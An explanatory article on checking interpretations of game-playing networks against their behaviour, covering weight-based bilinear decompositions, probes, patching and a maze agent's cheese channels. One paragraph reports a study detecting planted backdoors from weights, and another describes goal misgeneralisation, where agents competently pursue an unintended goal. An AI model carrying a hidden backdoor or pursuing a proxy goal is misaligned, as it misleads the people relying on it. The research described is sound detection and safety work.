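# Checking interpretations of a game-playing network against its behaviour on real observations

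## Game-playing agents, their networks and the claims made about them

A game-playing agent is a program that repeatedly receives a picture or description of a game and chooses a move, until the game ends. In the agents discussed here, a neural network chooses the moves. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training, not from a programmer. Nobody decides in advance what it should detect, so researchers try to find out afterwards by examining those settings and the intermediate numbers the network computes. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. It leads to claims about what an agent detects, what it aims at or how far ahead it plans, which researchers have to check against what the network does when the agent plays.

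*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, and claims that several channels of the agent's network track the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers, laid out like a coarse map of the maze, which the network computes afresh for every picture it receives. "This channel tracks the cheese" can mean three different things, and a test of one meaning may leave the other two untested.

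### Three meanings of "tracks the cheese"

The statement may be about the network's weights, the numbers that training fixed and that stay the same from maze to maze. It then means that the weights leading into the channel produce a large total for an image patch containing cheese and a small total for other patches. This is a *structural claim*, which a researcher can test by arithmetic on the weights without running the agent. It is false if a patch of wall produces as large a total as a patch of cheese.

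A *response claim* is about activations, the numbers that the network computes for one picture. Read this way, the statement means that the channel is active where the cheese is in the mazes the agent plays. A frame counts against it if the channel is inactive at the cheese's position or just as active somewhere else. "Tracks" also implies that the active spot moves when the cheese moves. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the channel always does this, but checking whether it usually does requires a count over many frames.

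The statement may also mean that the agent goes to the cheese because of what this channel contains. To test this *causal claim*, a researcher alters only this channel, so that it marks a different square, and measures the probabilities of the agent's moves. If they do not change, the claim is false for that maze. Silencing the channel tests only whether the agent needs it to reach the cheese. If the agent still reaches the cheese, the channel may still have contributed alongside others that carry the same information.

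None of these claims guarantees another. Weights suited to detecting cheese may detect some more common object just as well, and a channel may respond reliably to cheese while no later layer uses its output. If the cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze, those mazes can't distinguish a channel that detects cheese from one that is always active in that corner, or an agent that seeks cheese from one that always heads for that corner. Telling them apart requires a maze with the cheese somewhere else.

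Writers on interpretability make similar distinctions. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs: association (does A occur with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this one input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The response claim is about association. The causal claim needs intervention, and if it is meant to explain one particular move, it is a counterfactual. Structural claims have no rung of their own, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats them as a separate kind of argument. Among its reasons for calling a unit in an image classifier a curve detector, it lists separately the images that activate the unit, the algorithm read from its incoming weights, and the later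 units that use its output.

### From a game frame to a move

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to its key concepts, distinguishes the *state*, a complete description of the situation, from the *observation*, the part of the state that the agent receives at one step. The *policy* is the function that turns an observation *o* into probabilities over actions, written π(*a* | *o*). The agent either samples its action from these probabilities or takes the most probable one.

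Many agents also compute a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent keeps following its policy. Often one network produces both the policy and the value estimate, using mostly shared layers and a separate output, or head, for each. A feature that raises the value estimate does not necessarily change the move, so a causal claim has to specify which output is affected.

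One run of the agent through the game is a *rollout*. If ρ₀ gives the probability of the starting state s₀ and P the rules by which the game moves from state to state, a rollout τ has the probability

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

(The formula follows the common convention of writing the state, although the agent has only the observation.) The policy appears once per step, and each action helps determine the next observation, so changing one move at a junction can change everything the agent sees afterwards. A *real observation* is one that the agent receives by playing in its environment this way, as opposed to an image that a researcher has optimised or assembled to activate some part of the network.

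Three of the four games below have agents with *convolutional* layers. Such a layer takes in a stack of grids, at first one each for the red, green and blue in the picture, and slides a small block of weights, a filter, across them. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, write the output of filter *i* at position (α, β) as

$$u_{\alpha,\beta,i} = \sum_{j}\sum_{k_1}\sum_{k_2} U^{(i)}[j,k_1,k_2]\; X[j,\alpha+k_1,\beta+k_2],$$

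where *X* is the input, *j* runs over its grids, *k*₁ and *k*₂ run over the filter's small window, and *U* holds the weights. The outputs of one filter at all positions make up one *channel*. Usually a simple function follows, such as one that replaces negative numbers by zero, and the resulting channels are the input of the next layer.

A filter one pixel wide illustrates the difference between weights and activations. If its weights for red, green and blue are 1, 1 and −1, it outputs 2 for a pure yellow pixel (red and green at 1, blue at 0), 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one. These outputs are activations, which depend on the pixel, while the weights stay the same for every picture. It follows from the weights that the filter responds more strongly to yellow than to white or black. Whether it singles out yellow cheese in play also depends on how much else in the maze is yellow or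 white, which can't be determined from the weights.

A *feature* is a channel, or a weighted combination of channels, that someone claims represents a thing in the game. Olah and colleagues call such a combination a direction because it defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Joshi and colleagues instead use "feature" for any subspace of a network's internal representation, and treat its meaning as a separate question to investigate by experiment.

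### Ways of reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the game from the network's activations. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call the thing to be predicted a concept, meaning a rule that assigns each input, or each square of a board, to one of a fixed set of classes. An example is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the agent's later layers may not use it.

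Testing a causal claim requires changing the network's computation. *Ablation* removes a component, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. *Activation patching*, which Mini and colleagues call resampling, runs the network on two observations and copies chosen activations from one run into the other. For example, maze A might have its cheese at the bottom and maze B at the top. If the causal claim is true, copying the cheese channel from B into a run on A should send the mouse upwards. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, patch between chess positions that differ in one small detail, such as an added or missing piece, because very different boards would differ in too many activations at once. *Steering* adds to activations or rewrites them to produce a behaviour the researcher has predicted, for instance by writing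 a large number into one square of the cheese channel.

According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), these interventions test whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution", meaning a stated range of inputs. The interventions also rest on assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list several for patching: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property in question. They argue that anyone making a causal claim should state such assumptions and stress-test at least one of them. A large effect shows that the altered activations can matter, but does not by itself show that the agent ordinarily relies on them.

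### The four games

**Mazes.** *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the maze game as part of the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 small video games for which a program can generate unlimited new levels. The player is a mouse in a maze from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and is rewarded only for reaching the single piece of cheese. The network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image.

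**CoinRun**, from the same benchmark, is a platformer in which the player starts at the far left and must get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. An earlier release drew the player's velocity on the image, but the Procgen version does not, so two networks described as playing CoinRun may have received different information.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) introduced altered versions of both games to study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. In training, the cheese is always in or near the top right corner in one game, and the coin is always at the end of the level in the other. In testing, the cheese or coin may be anywhere. An agent that runs into a saw has failed in capability, whereas one that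 dodges every saw but runs past the coin to the end wall is still capable and appears to have a different goal.

Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent's reward in the new environment be low, and that its rollouts be more probable, on average, under the hypothesis that it is optimising some reward than under the hypothesis that it is an unoptimised device. They also name two preconditions. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy, such as "go right", must agree with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a similar definition based on proxy goals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation as one way AI systems can become misaligned. It matters for checking interpretations because an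 observer watching the agent train cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same moves throughout training.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the game as a classic planning problem for that reason. The networks studied are convolutional and recurrent. Because they are recurrent, they carry activations from one step to the next, and their moves depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. Some, such as those in the work of Bush and colleagues, receive a symbolic board, while the network that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analyse in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) receives a colour picture.

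**Chess.** Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network learns from self-play games. Its policy head learns to reproduce how often the search visited each move, and its value head learns to predict the result of the game. The studies covered here switch off the search and use the policy head's move probabilities from a single pass through the network.

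Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It has a list of activations for each of the 64 squares rather than channels in the sense used above, so claims about Leela usually concern a particular square at a particular layer. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. The original network also takes earlier positions of the game as input. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a version by Jenner and colleagues that takes only the current board as input, so that a researcher can edit a position without inventing a history for it.

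### Why games suit this work

The game program stores the exact position of the cheese, the boxes or the king, so a researcher can automatically check over thousands of frames whether a channel is active at the cheese. With photographs, somebody would first have to label every picture and decide the doubtful cases.

Observations are also easy to make and edit. A researcher can generate a maze, then move the cheese and leave every wall in place, so that the two observations differ only in the feature the claim is about. In the Procgen games, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. If two runs of a level use the same random draws for choosing actions, any difference between them must therefore come from what the researcher changed.

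Finally, a game-playing agent's behaviour can be scored. The mouse either reaches the cheese or doesn't, a Sokoban level is either solved or unsolved, and a chess puzzle has a known winning line. Chess also appeals to Jenner and colleagues because people know how to write a chess engine by hand, and so know what kind of reasoning to look for inside a network that has learned the game.

These conveniences also carry risks. Researchers can create boards that would never come up in play, and a network's response to those may be a poor guide to its response to the rest. Joshi and colleagues also warn that people tend to project familiar concepts onto a network's structure. In a maze with one mouse and one piece of cheese, researchers already have the concept "cheese" in mind before they examine a channel.

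## What can be concluded from the weights alone

A researcher can test a structural claim without looking at any frames from the game. Supporters of reading weights regard this as the method's main advantage, for three reasons. First, the weights and the architecture together fix the function, so the same input (with the same carried-over activations, if the network is recurrent) always produces the same output. Second, researchers know the weights exactly, whereas anything measured on a sample of observations carries sampling error. Third, whatever follows from the weights by algebra is true for every input, including inputs that nobody thought to test.

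Analysing the weights alone matters most when someone may have hidden a backdoor in the network. A backdoor is a response that an attacker trains into a network and that only a particular trigger input sets off. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, point out that methods based on activations can't find a backdoor unless the researcher already has the trigger. They trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny transformers, each with about 2,000 parameters. None of the transformers used in training had a backdoor. On the type of attack that leaves the clearest trace in the weights, the language model gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one in 93% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% over a mix of four attacks, and 74% for an attack that routed the trigger along a different path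 through the network. The researchers could measure these rates only because they had planted the backdoors. They conclude that their method picks up statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism itself.

The three premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, but the conclusion is about the function as a whole, and an agent's behaviour depends only on the function's values at the observations the agent receives. In the formula for the probability of a rollout, the weights determine only the policy π. The distribution of starting states ρ₀ and the rules P belong to the game and can't be derived from the weights. A maze frame of 64×64 pixels with three colour channels consists of 12,288 numbers. Most ways of filling in those numbers look like television static, so a structure in the weights that greatly changes the network's output on static may have no effect on its output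 on mazes.

### A layer simple enough to read exactly

Most networks pass each weighted sum through a function such as the one that replaces negative numbers by zero. Which weights have an effect then depends on which sums came out positive, and so on the input. A *bilinear* layer has no such function. Each of its outputs is the product of two weighted sums of the same input *x*:

$$g(x) = (w\cdot x)(v\cdot x).$$

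Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to take such a layer apart. Multiplying out the brackets gives one weight for every pair of input numbers:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i,j} w_i v_j\, x_i x_j = x^{T}(w v^{T})\,x.$$

The products $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are the same number, so only the sum of their two weights affects the output, and one can divide that sum equally between them. This gives the symmetric *interaction matrix*

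$$Q = \tfrac12\,(w v^{T} + v w^{T}),\qquad g(x) = x^{T} Q\, x .$$

Every symmetric matrix has an eigendecomposition. There are perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and so on, each of length one, which the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. The factor λᵢ by which it does so is the eigenvalue, and the direction eᵢ is the eigenvector. In terms of these directions the output is

$$g(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

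Each term measures how strongly the input matches one pattern (an eigenvector), squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. The pattern raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because the match is squared, reversing the sign of every number in a pattern doesn't change its effect. Each term involves only one eigenvector, so a researcher can interpret the eigenvectors one at a time. In a convolutional layer, *x* is the patch under the filter's window, and the eigenvectors are themselves small filters, called *eigenfilters*.

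All of this is exact, and it is tempting to take the size of an eigenvalue as the importance of its pattern. The smallest possible example shows what can go wrong. Let w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so that the output is simply x₁x₂. Then

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_1x_2=\tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^{2}-\tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^{2}.$$

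The eigenvalues are +½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Judged by the weights alone, the two patterns are equally important. However, on the input (3, 3) the first term is 9 and the second is 0, and on the nearly equal input (3.1, 2.9) they are 9 and −0.01. Suppose the two inputs are always equal in play, as two pixels of the same evenly coloured square would be. The second term is then zero in every frame, and changing its eigenvalue from −½ to −50 would not alter any output during play.

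The same calculation works for any bilinear output. Averaged over the observations in play, the contribution of one term is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_i (e_i\cdot x)^2\big] = \lambda_i\; e_i^{T} M\, e_i,\qquad M = \mathbb{E}[x x^{T}].$$

The eigenvalue and eigenvector can be computed from the weights, but the matrix M, which records how large the inputs are and how they vary together, depends on the game and the agent's own moves. Ranking patterns by eigenvalue alone amounts to assuming that inputs are equally large, on average, in every direction. This assumption is badly wrong for images, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Even an average over frames can understate the importance of a pattern that appears in one frame in a thousand but decides the game there.

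### At most two eigenvalues for each channel

Multiplying any vector *x* by the interaction matrix of a single output gives

$$Qx = \tfrac12\big[(v\cdot x)\,w + (w\cdot x)\,v\big],$$

which is a combination of *w* and *v* whatever *x* is. If *e* is an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, then e = Qe/λ, so *e* is also a combination of *w* and *v*. All such combinations lie in one plane (or on one line, if *w* and *v* are parallel), and a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. One bilinear output channel therefore has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, even if it has thousands of inputs.

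There is also a formula for them. If neither weight vector is zero,

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \tfrac12\big(w\cdot v \pm |w||v|\big),\quad\text{with eigenvectors along}\quad \frac{w}{|w|}\pm\frac{v}{|v|}.$$

Since |w||v| is at least as large as |w·v|, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative unless *w* and *v* are parallel, in which case only one is nonzero. This is true of random weights as well as trained ones, so a researcher who reports that a channel has one pattern that excites it and one that inhibits it has reported only a fact of algebra. To learn something about the game, the researcher has to examine what the two patterns look like and whether they occur in play. This applies to every channel in the maze agent of Oozeer and colleagues, whose convolutional layers are bilinear.

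The interaction matrix of a single channel has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. If a later layer uses a weighted combination of channels, with weight uₐ on channel *a*, the interaction matrix of that combination is the sum of uₐQₐ. Each channel can add two more nonzero eigenvalues, up to the number of inputs. If the combined matrix still has only a few large eigenvalues, that reveals something about what training produced.

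### Bilinear layers in image classifiers and language models

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, they took the combination of outputs that raises that digit's score and decomposed the combination's interaction matrix into eigenvectors. Few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top, in two positions, and the next two matched the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but generally matched features that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. Networks of the same size from different training runs had similar leading eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means identical).

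They then deleted all but a handful of eigenvectors per digit, which lowered accuracy by only 0.01%. They had to run the shortened network on digits to measure this, so the figure shows that the deleted terms hardly affect the classification of images like those. They could not have learned this from the weights alone, for the same reason as in the two-input example.

A better test of the reading uses a task with a known answer. In a public challenge, researchers had to find the rule a network used to label MNIST images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. An earlier solution had required the dataset and a hint about what to look for. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the target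 image. That single term also covers the negative, because it squares the input's projection onto the eigenvector. The result is impressive, but the task suits a squared projection unusually well, and the method does not work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

Pearce and colleagues also found a weakness by examining the weights. In networks trained without added noise, leading eigenvectors put weight on scattered pixels near the edge of the image. Fewer than 1% of the training images have anything there, so these pixels have almost no effect on how the network reads ordinary digits. Without running the network, the researchers used them to build an adversarial mask, a faint pattern added to an image to make the network misread it. Another mask, built from an eigenvector for the digit 3, worked on a network trained with noise to make it more robust. Both masks lowered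 accuracy more than randomly scrambled versions of them did. The edge pixels support both sides of the dispute, because an inspection of typical digits would have missed them, but a description of how the network reads typical digits could leave them out.

In language models the evidence is weaker and the method also needs data. A layer deep inside a network has no ready-made list of meaningful outputs to decompose, so Pearce and colleagues take theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder learns these features from the model's activations on a body of text. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they picked out by hand a feature that activates on words such as "not" and makes words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions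 work like an AND gate, in that a negation and a context that favours negative words activate it together, while either alone does little. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which the algebra did not guarantee because the feature combines many channels.

The activation predicted from those two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual activation, which accounts for about 44% of the variance. At large activations, the correlation was 0.76. Across many features in three language models, predictions from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active. However, the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed.

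These advantages require building the network with bilinear layers or converting it to use them. Bilinear layers seem to perform only slightly worse. When small language models were trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear version reached a loss (prediction error) of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the same model with SwiGLU, a type of layer common in current models. The difference almost disappeared when training time was equal.

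### Large weights without a function

*Circuit Insights*, by Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), contains a clear example of a misleading interpretation. Their method, WeightLens, describes features of ordinary language models from the weights. It uses transcoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce what a layer does using many features, only a few of which are active at once. An earlier feature's influence on a later one is then its activation, which depends on the text, multiplied by a connection strength, which depends only on the weights. To find out what a feature detects, one can list the tokens (words or pieces of words) most strongly connected to it.

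For one feature in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the list of most strongly connected tokens began with "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of these activates the feature, which responds to the word "all" in real text. On the prompt "The team completed all", the largest contribution (8.91) came from the token "all", and the second largest (8.03) came from an earlier feature that also responds to "all". The list for that earlier feature was correct, since it had strong connections to "All", "all" and "ALL". The procedure therefore described one feature correctly and produced nonsense for the other. The connections were large in both cases, and nobody could have told the two apart without running the model.

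WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, keeps only connections that are statistical outliers, collects the tokens they point to, runs each token through the model by itself, and discards those that fail to activate the feature. After this check, 58.8% of features in GPT-2 still had a description, compared with 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. A token by itself is a very artificial input, and the check can also discard relevant tokens. For example, one feature activates on Python code for drawing graphs and has a sensible connection to words such as "plotted", but the check discards those words because they don't activate the feature on their own. It keeps "receptor" instead, which activates the feature but explains little of its behaviour.

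Researchers at the AI company Anthropic explain strong connections of this kind by *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in by letting their directions overlap. Three features that share two numbers might lie 120° apart. If the network uses the same directions for writing and reading, the connection between any two of them is cos 120° = −½, even if the task requires no connection. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections *interference weights* and defines them in two ways. One definition is the difference between the observed weights and those an uncompressed network would have. The other is any weight whose removal does not increase the loss. Both require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

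Olah, Turner and Conerly trained toy networks to pass 100 features through 20 numbers and reproduce them, so they knew that each feature should ideally connect only to itself. Spurious connections between features, called interference weights, appeared as predicted. In a more complicated version, with 128 features in 16 numbers, genuine and spurious weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. Comparing two training runs helps somewhat, because in the simpler version the genuine weights were large and positive in both runs, while the spurious weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers present these results as preliminary. They also stress that interference weights are real connections and may be one cause of adversarial examples, so whether to ignore them depends on the question being studied.

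*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) computed about 331 million connections between the tokens, text positions, features and outputs of a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The strongest connection on the direct path from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, and whenever this connection changes the model's prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

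They gave each connection two scores. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when they remove the connection. *Effectiveness* estimates how much its removal changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where *a* lists the connection's contributions to the scores of the possible outputs and *p* their probabilities. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from the same token. Other parts of the network almost always outvote it.

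Both helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Sometimes the largest were useful. For example, the strongest connections of a feature that responds to Chinese text predict parts of Chinese characters. Deleting the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But roughly half of a random sample of connections were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a very small model. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better features, rather than scoring connections differently, would make the remaining connections interpretable.

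Both scores are averages over text, like the matrix M in the bilinear case. *Target-weighted expected residual attribution*, a method from Anthropic's 2025 work that needs less compute, also averages over text. It strengthens connections between features that are often active together and weakens the rest. It addresses a problem seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, where many connections linked features that were never active together in millions of tokens. As Golimblevskaia and colleagues note, the adjusted connections can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the dataset, so the result is no longer a reading of the weights alone. If one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the method also weakens the connection responsible for the suppression.

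### Reading one component at a time

Even a connection that matters may be impossible to interpret on its own. The same small language model contains a feature that activates at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct connections come from positions in the text, which suggests that its activation depends on position. But a second path, through the attention layer, carries almost exactly the opposite signal. Turner and colleagues plotted one signal against the other and found a slope of −0.993. The two add up to a roughly constant amount, which removes the apparent sensitivity to position.

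*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also bases its argument on cancellation. Its transformers learned to continue strings of balanced brackets of several types, such as "[()]". A programmer would use a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do the same by attending to the last unmatched open bracket. Wen and colleagues proved that for a two-layer transformer of a certain form to predict optimally at every length, the contributions of each matched pair of brackets to the second layer's attention output must cancel. Stack-like attention isn't necessary, because many attention patterns meet this condition, including a uniform one that gives every earlier position the same weight regardless of the brackets. Transformers with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

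In Wen and colleagues' experiments, standard training also produced widely different attention patterns, most of them not stack-like, in networks that were at least 97% accurate. They further prove that almost any sufficiently large transformer with random weights can be made to approximate a chosen smaller transformer by setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. The remaining weights are still random numbers, so the function comes only from which ones remain and how they combine. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that inspecting single weight matrices succeeds, though it does not show that such inspection always fails, because trained networks need not have this structure. Wen and colleagues add that their results do not conflict with attempts to understand a network's circuits as a whole.

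One response is to train networks with fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes transformers trained with the great majority of their weights at zero. The aim is to get circuits simple enough to understand weight by weight, without using a second network, whose choice of features might shape the explanation. According to Turner and colleagues, who review this line of work, making the weights sparser reduces capability somewhat, and a replication by Drori found that small, readable circuits can still be unfaithful to what the model computes. Even a small circuit therefore needs checking against the network's behaviour.

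### Limits of explanations built from data

Defenders of weight-based methods, including Pearce and colleagues, reply that methods which depend on a dataset may perform poorly outside it. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern about how researchers interpret CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Researchers usually describe its attention heads by collecting their activations on a large set of photographs, so any bias in the photographs enters the description. Gentile and colleagues instead decompose the matrix that determines what information a head can pass on, and match the resulting directions with words. One direction in the last layers matched shades of red, and another matched winter scenes.

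The two-input example shows how strong this reply is. If x₁ and x₂ were equal in every observation, a researcher working from data could describe the output as the square of the average input, and this would fit every observation. For a new input (3, −3), that description gives 0, but the true output is −9. The researcher could have predicted this from the eigendecomposition, because the pattern (1, −1) had no effect only while the inputs were equal. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner faces a similar change when the cheese is placed elsewhere, and its weights already determine how it will respond to each new frame.

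The weights do not indicate which of the many inert patterns a new level will activate. To predict this, the researcher must have some idea of the new observations or generate them. Gentile and colleagues concede a version of this in a footnote, where they note that a direction's contribution depends on how well the inputs match it and on where the head attends. In a deep network the same problem arises at every layer, because the inputs to a later layer are activations that earlier layers produce from real frames.

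Some claims need no observations at all. If every filter in the first layer gives zero weight to blue, the network can't respond to blue in any game. A researcher can also put a limit on what a simplified description leaves out. If the eigenvalues dropped from a bilinear output are all at most ε in size, then the output changes by at most

$$\Big|\sum_{i\ \text{dropped}}\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2\Big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,|x|^2$$

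for every input *x*. Pearce and colleagues suggest that guarantees of this type could eventually be useful for safety. The price of covering every input is that the bound can be far too cautious for the inputs that occur. Dropping the second term of the two-input example could, according to the bound, change the output on (3, 3) by as much as 9, when in fact it changes nothing.

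## A maze agent whose weights were decomposed and then tested on mazes

In December 2024, Oozeer and colleagues applied the bilinear method to a game-playing agent. They decomposed the agent's weights into patterns, then ran the agent in mazes with some of those patterns removed. This connects a structural claim to behaviour more directly than the work on digits or text does. Their results are mixed, and one of the experiments that look most convincing could have had only one outcome.

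### The bilinear agent

Oozeer and colleagues started with IMPALA, a convolutional architecture named after a training method published in 2018. IMPALA normally uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They replaced the ReLUs with layers that each multiply the outputs of two filters. They trained this bilinear network, called Bimpala, and the ReLU version on four Procgen games. Bimpala did about as well as the ReLU version and occasionally better, although they were not aiming to improve performance.

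Similar scores show that an agent can have bilinear layers without playing noticeably worse, but not that the two agents work the same way inside. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms. Findings about Bimpala's filters therefore may not hold for the ReLU agent, and learning how that agent finds cheese still requires examining it directly.

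The decomposition is also exact for only one layer at a time. Oozeer and colleagues say they did not address several common components of convolutional networks, including pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and which one is largest depends on the frame. The sum of squared matches that describes one layer therefore doesn't extend through a pooling step to the next. The researchers left the interaction between eigenvectors of successive layers to future work.

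### From a cheese probe to eigenfilters

A middle layer of a maze agent, like one deep inside a language model, has no ready-made output to decompose. Oozeer and colleagues used a probe to find a suitable combination of channels, and worked in four steps.

They first generated 2,000 mazes with cheese and 2,000 without, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart from a layer's activations. In every maze with cheese, the cheese was at the same position, (8, 14). If A[c, p] is the activation of channel *c* at position *p*, the probe's score is

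$$s = b + \sum_{c,p} W[c,p]\,A[c,p],$$

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*.

The second step was to separate *what* the probe looks for from *where* it looks. The weights *W* form a table with one row per channel and one column per position. A singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of simple ones:

$$W[c,p] = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i[c]\, m_i[p].$$

Each component has a channel direction *uᵢ*, which mixes the channels into a single map, and a spatial pattern *mᵢ*, which weights each position on that map. The singular value σᵢ measures the component's size.

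Next, they took the channel direction of the largest component, *u*₁, and decomposed the preceding bilinear convolution towards it. This means computing the eigenvectors of the combined interaction matrix

$$Q = \sum_c u_1[c]\,Q_c .$$

The eigenvectors are eigenfilters that together produce exactly the signal *u*₁ picks out.

Finally, they compared the activations of these eigenfilters on pairs of mazes, one with cheese and one without. An eigenfilter that helps detect cheese should activate differently on the two mazes.

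The arithmetic in the third step uses only weights, but the direction *u*₁ comes from 4,000 labelled mazes, and the last step uses mazes again. The protocol is therefore a hybrid, like the one Pearce and colleagues used for language models. It uses data to identify a signal, then uses the weights to find what produces it.

### What the cheese probe can show

The probe on the first convolutional layer had an F1 score of 99.88%. F1 combines the share of the probe's "cheese" predictions that are correct with the share of cheese mazes that it detects. On 4,000 mazes, half of them with cheese, this score would mean about five mistakes.

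The classifier could score this well even if the agent had not learned to detect cheese, because the cheese is visible in the image the first layer receives and is always in the same place. A classifier can tell the two sets of mazes apart by checking the colour of a few pixels around (8, 14), and a weighted sum of the raw image could do this about as well. The first layer only has to preserve the difference. Later layers could raise the score by at most 0.12 percentage points, so comparing scores across layers can't show where in the network cheese detection develops, if it develops at all.

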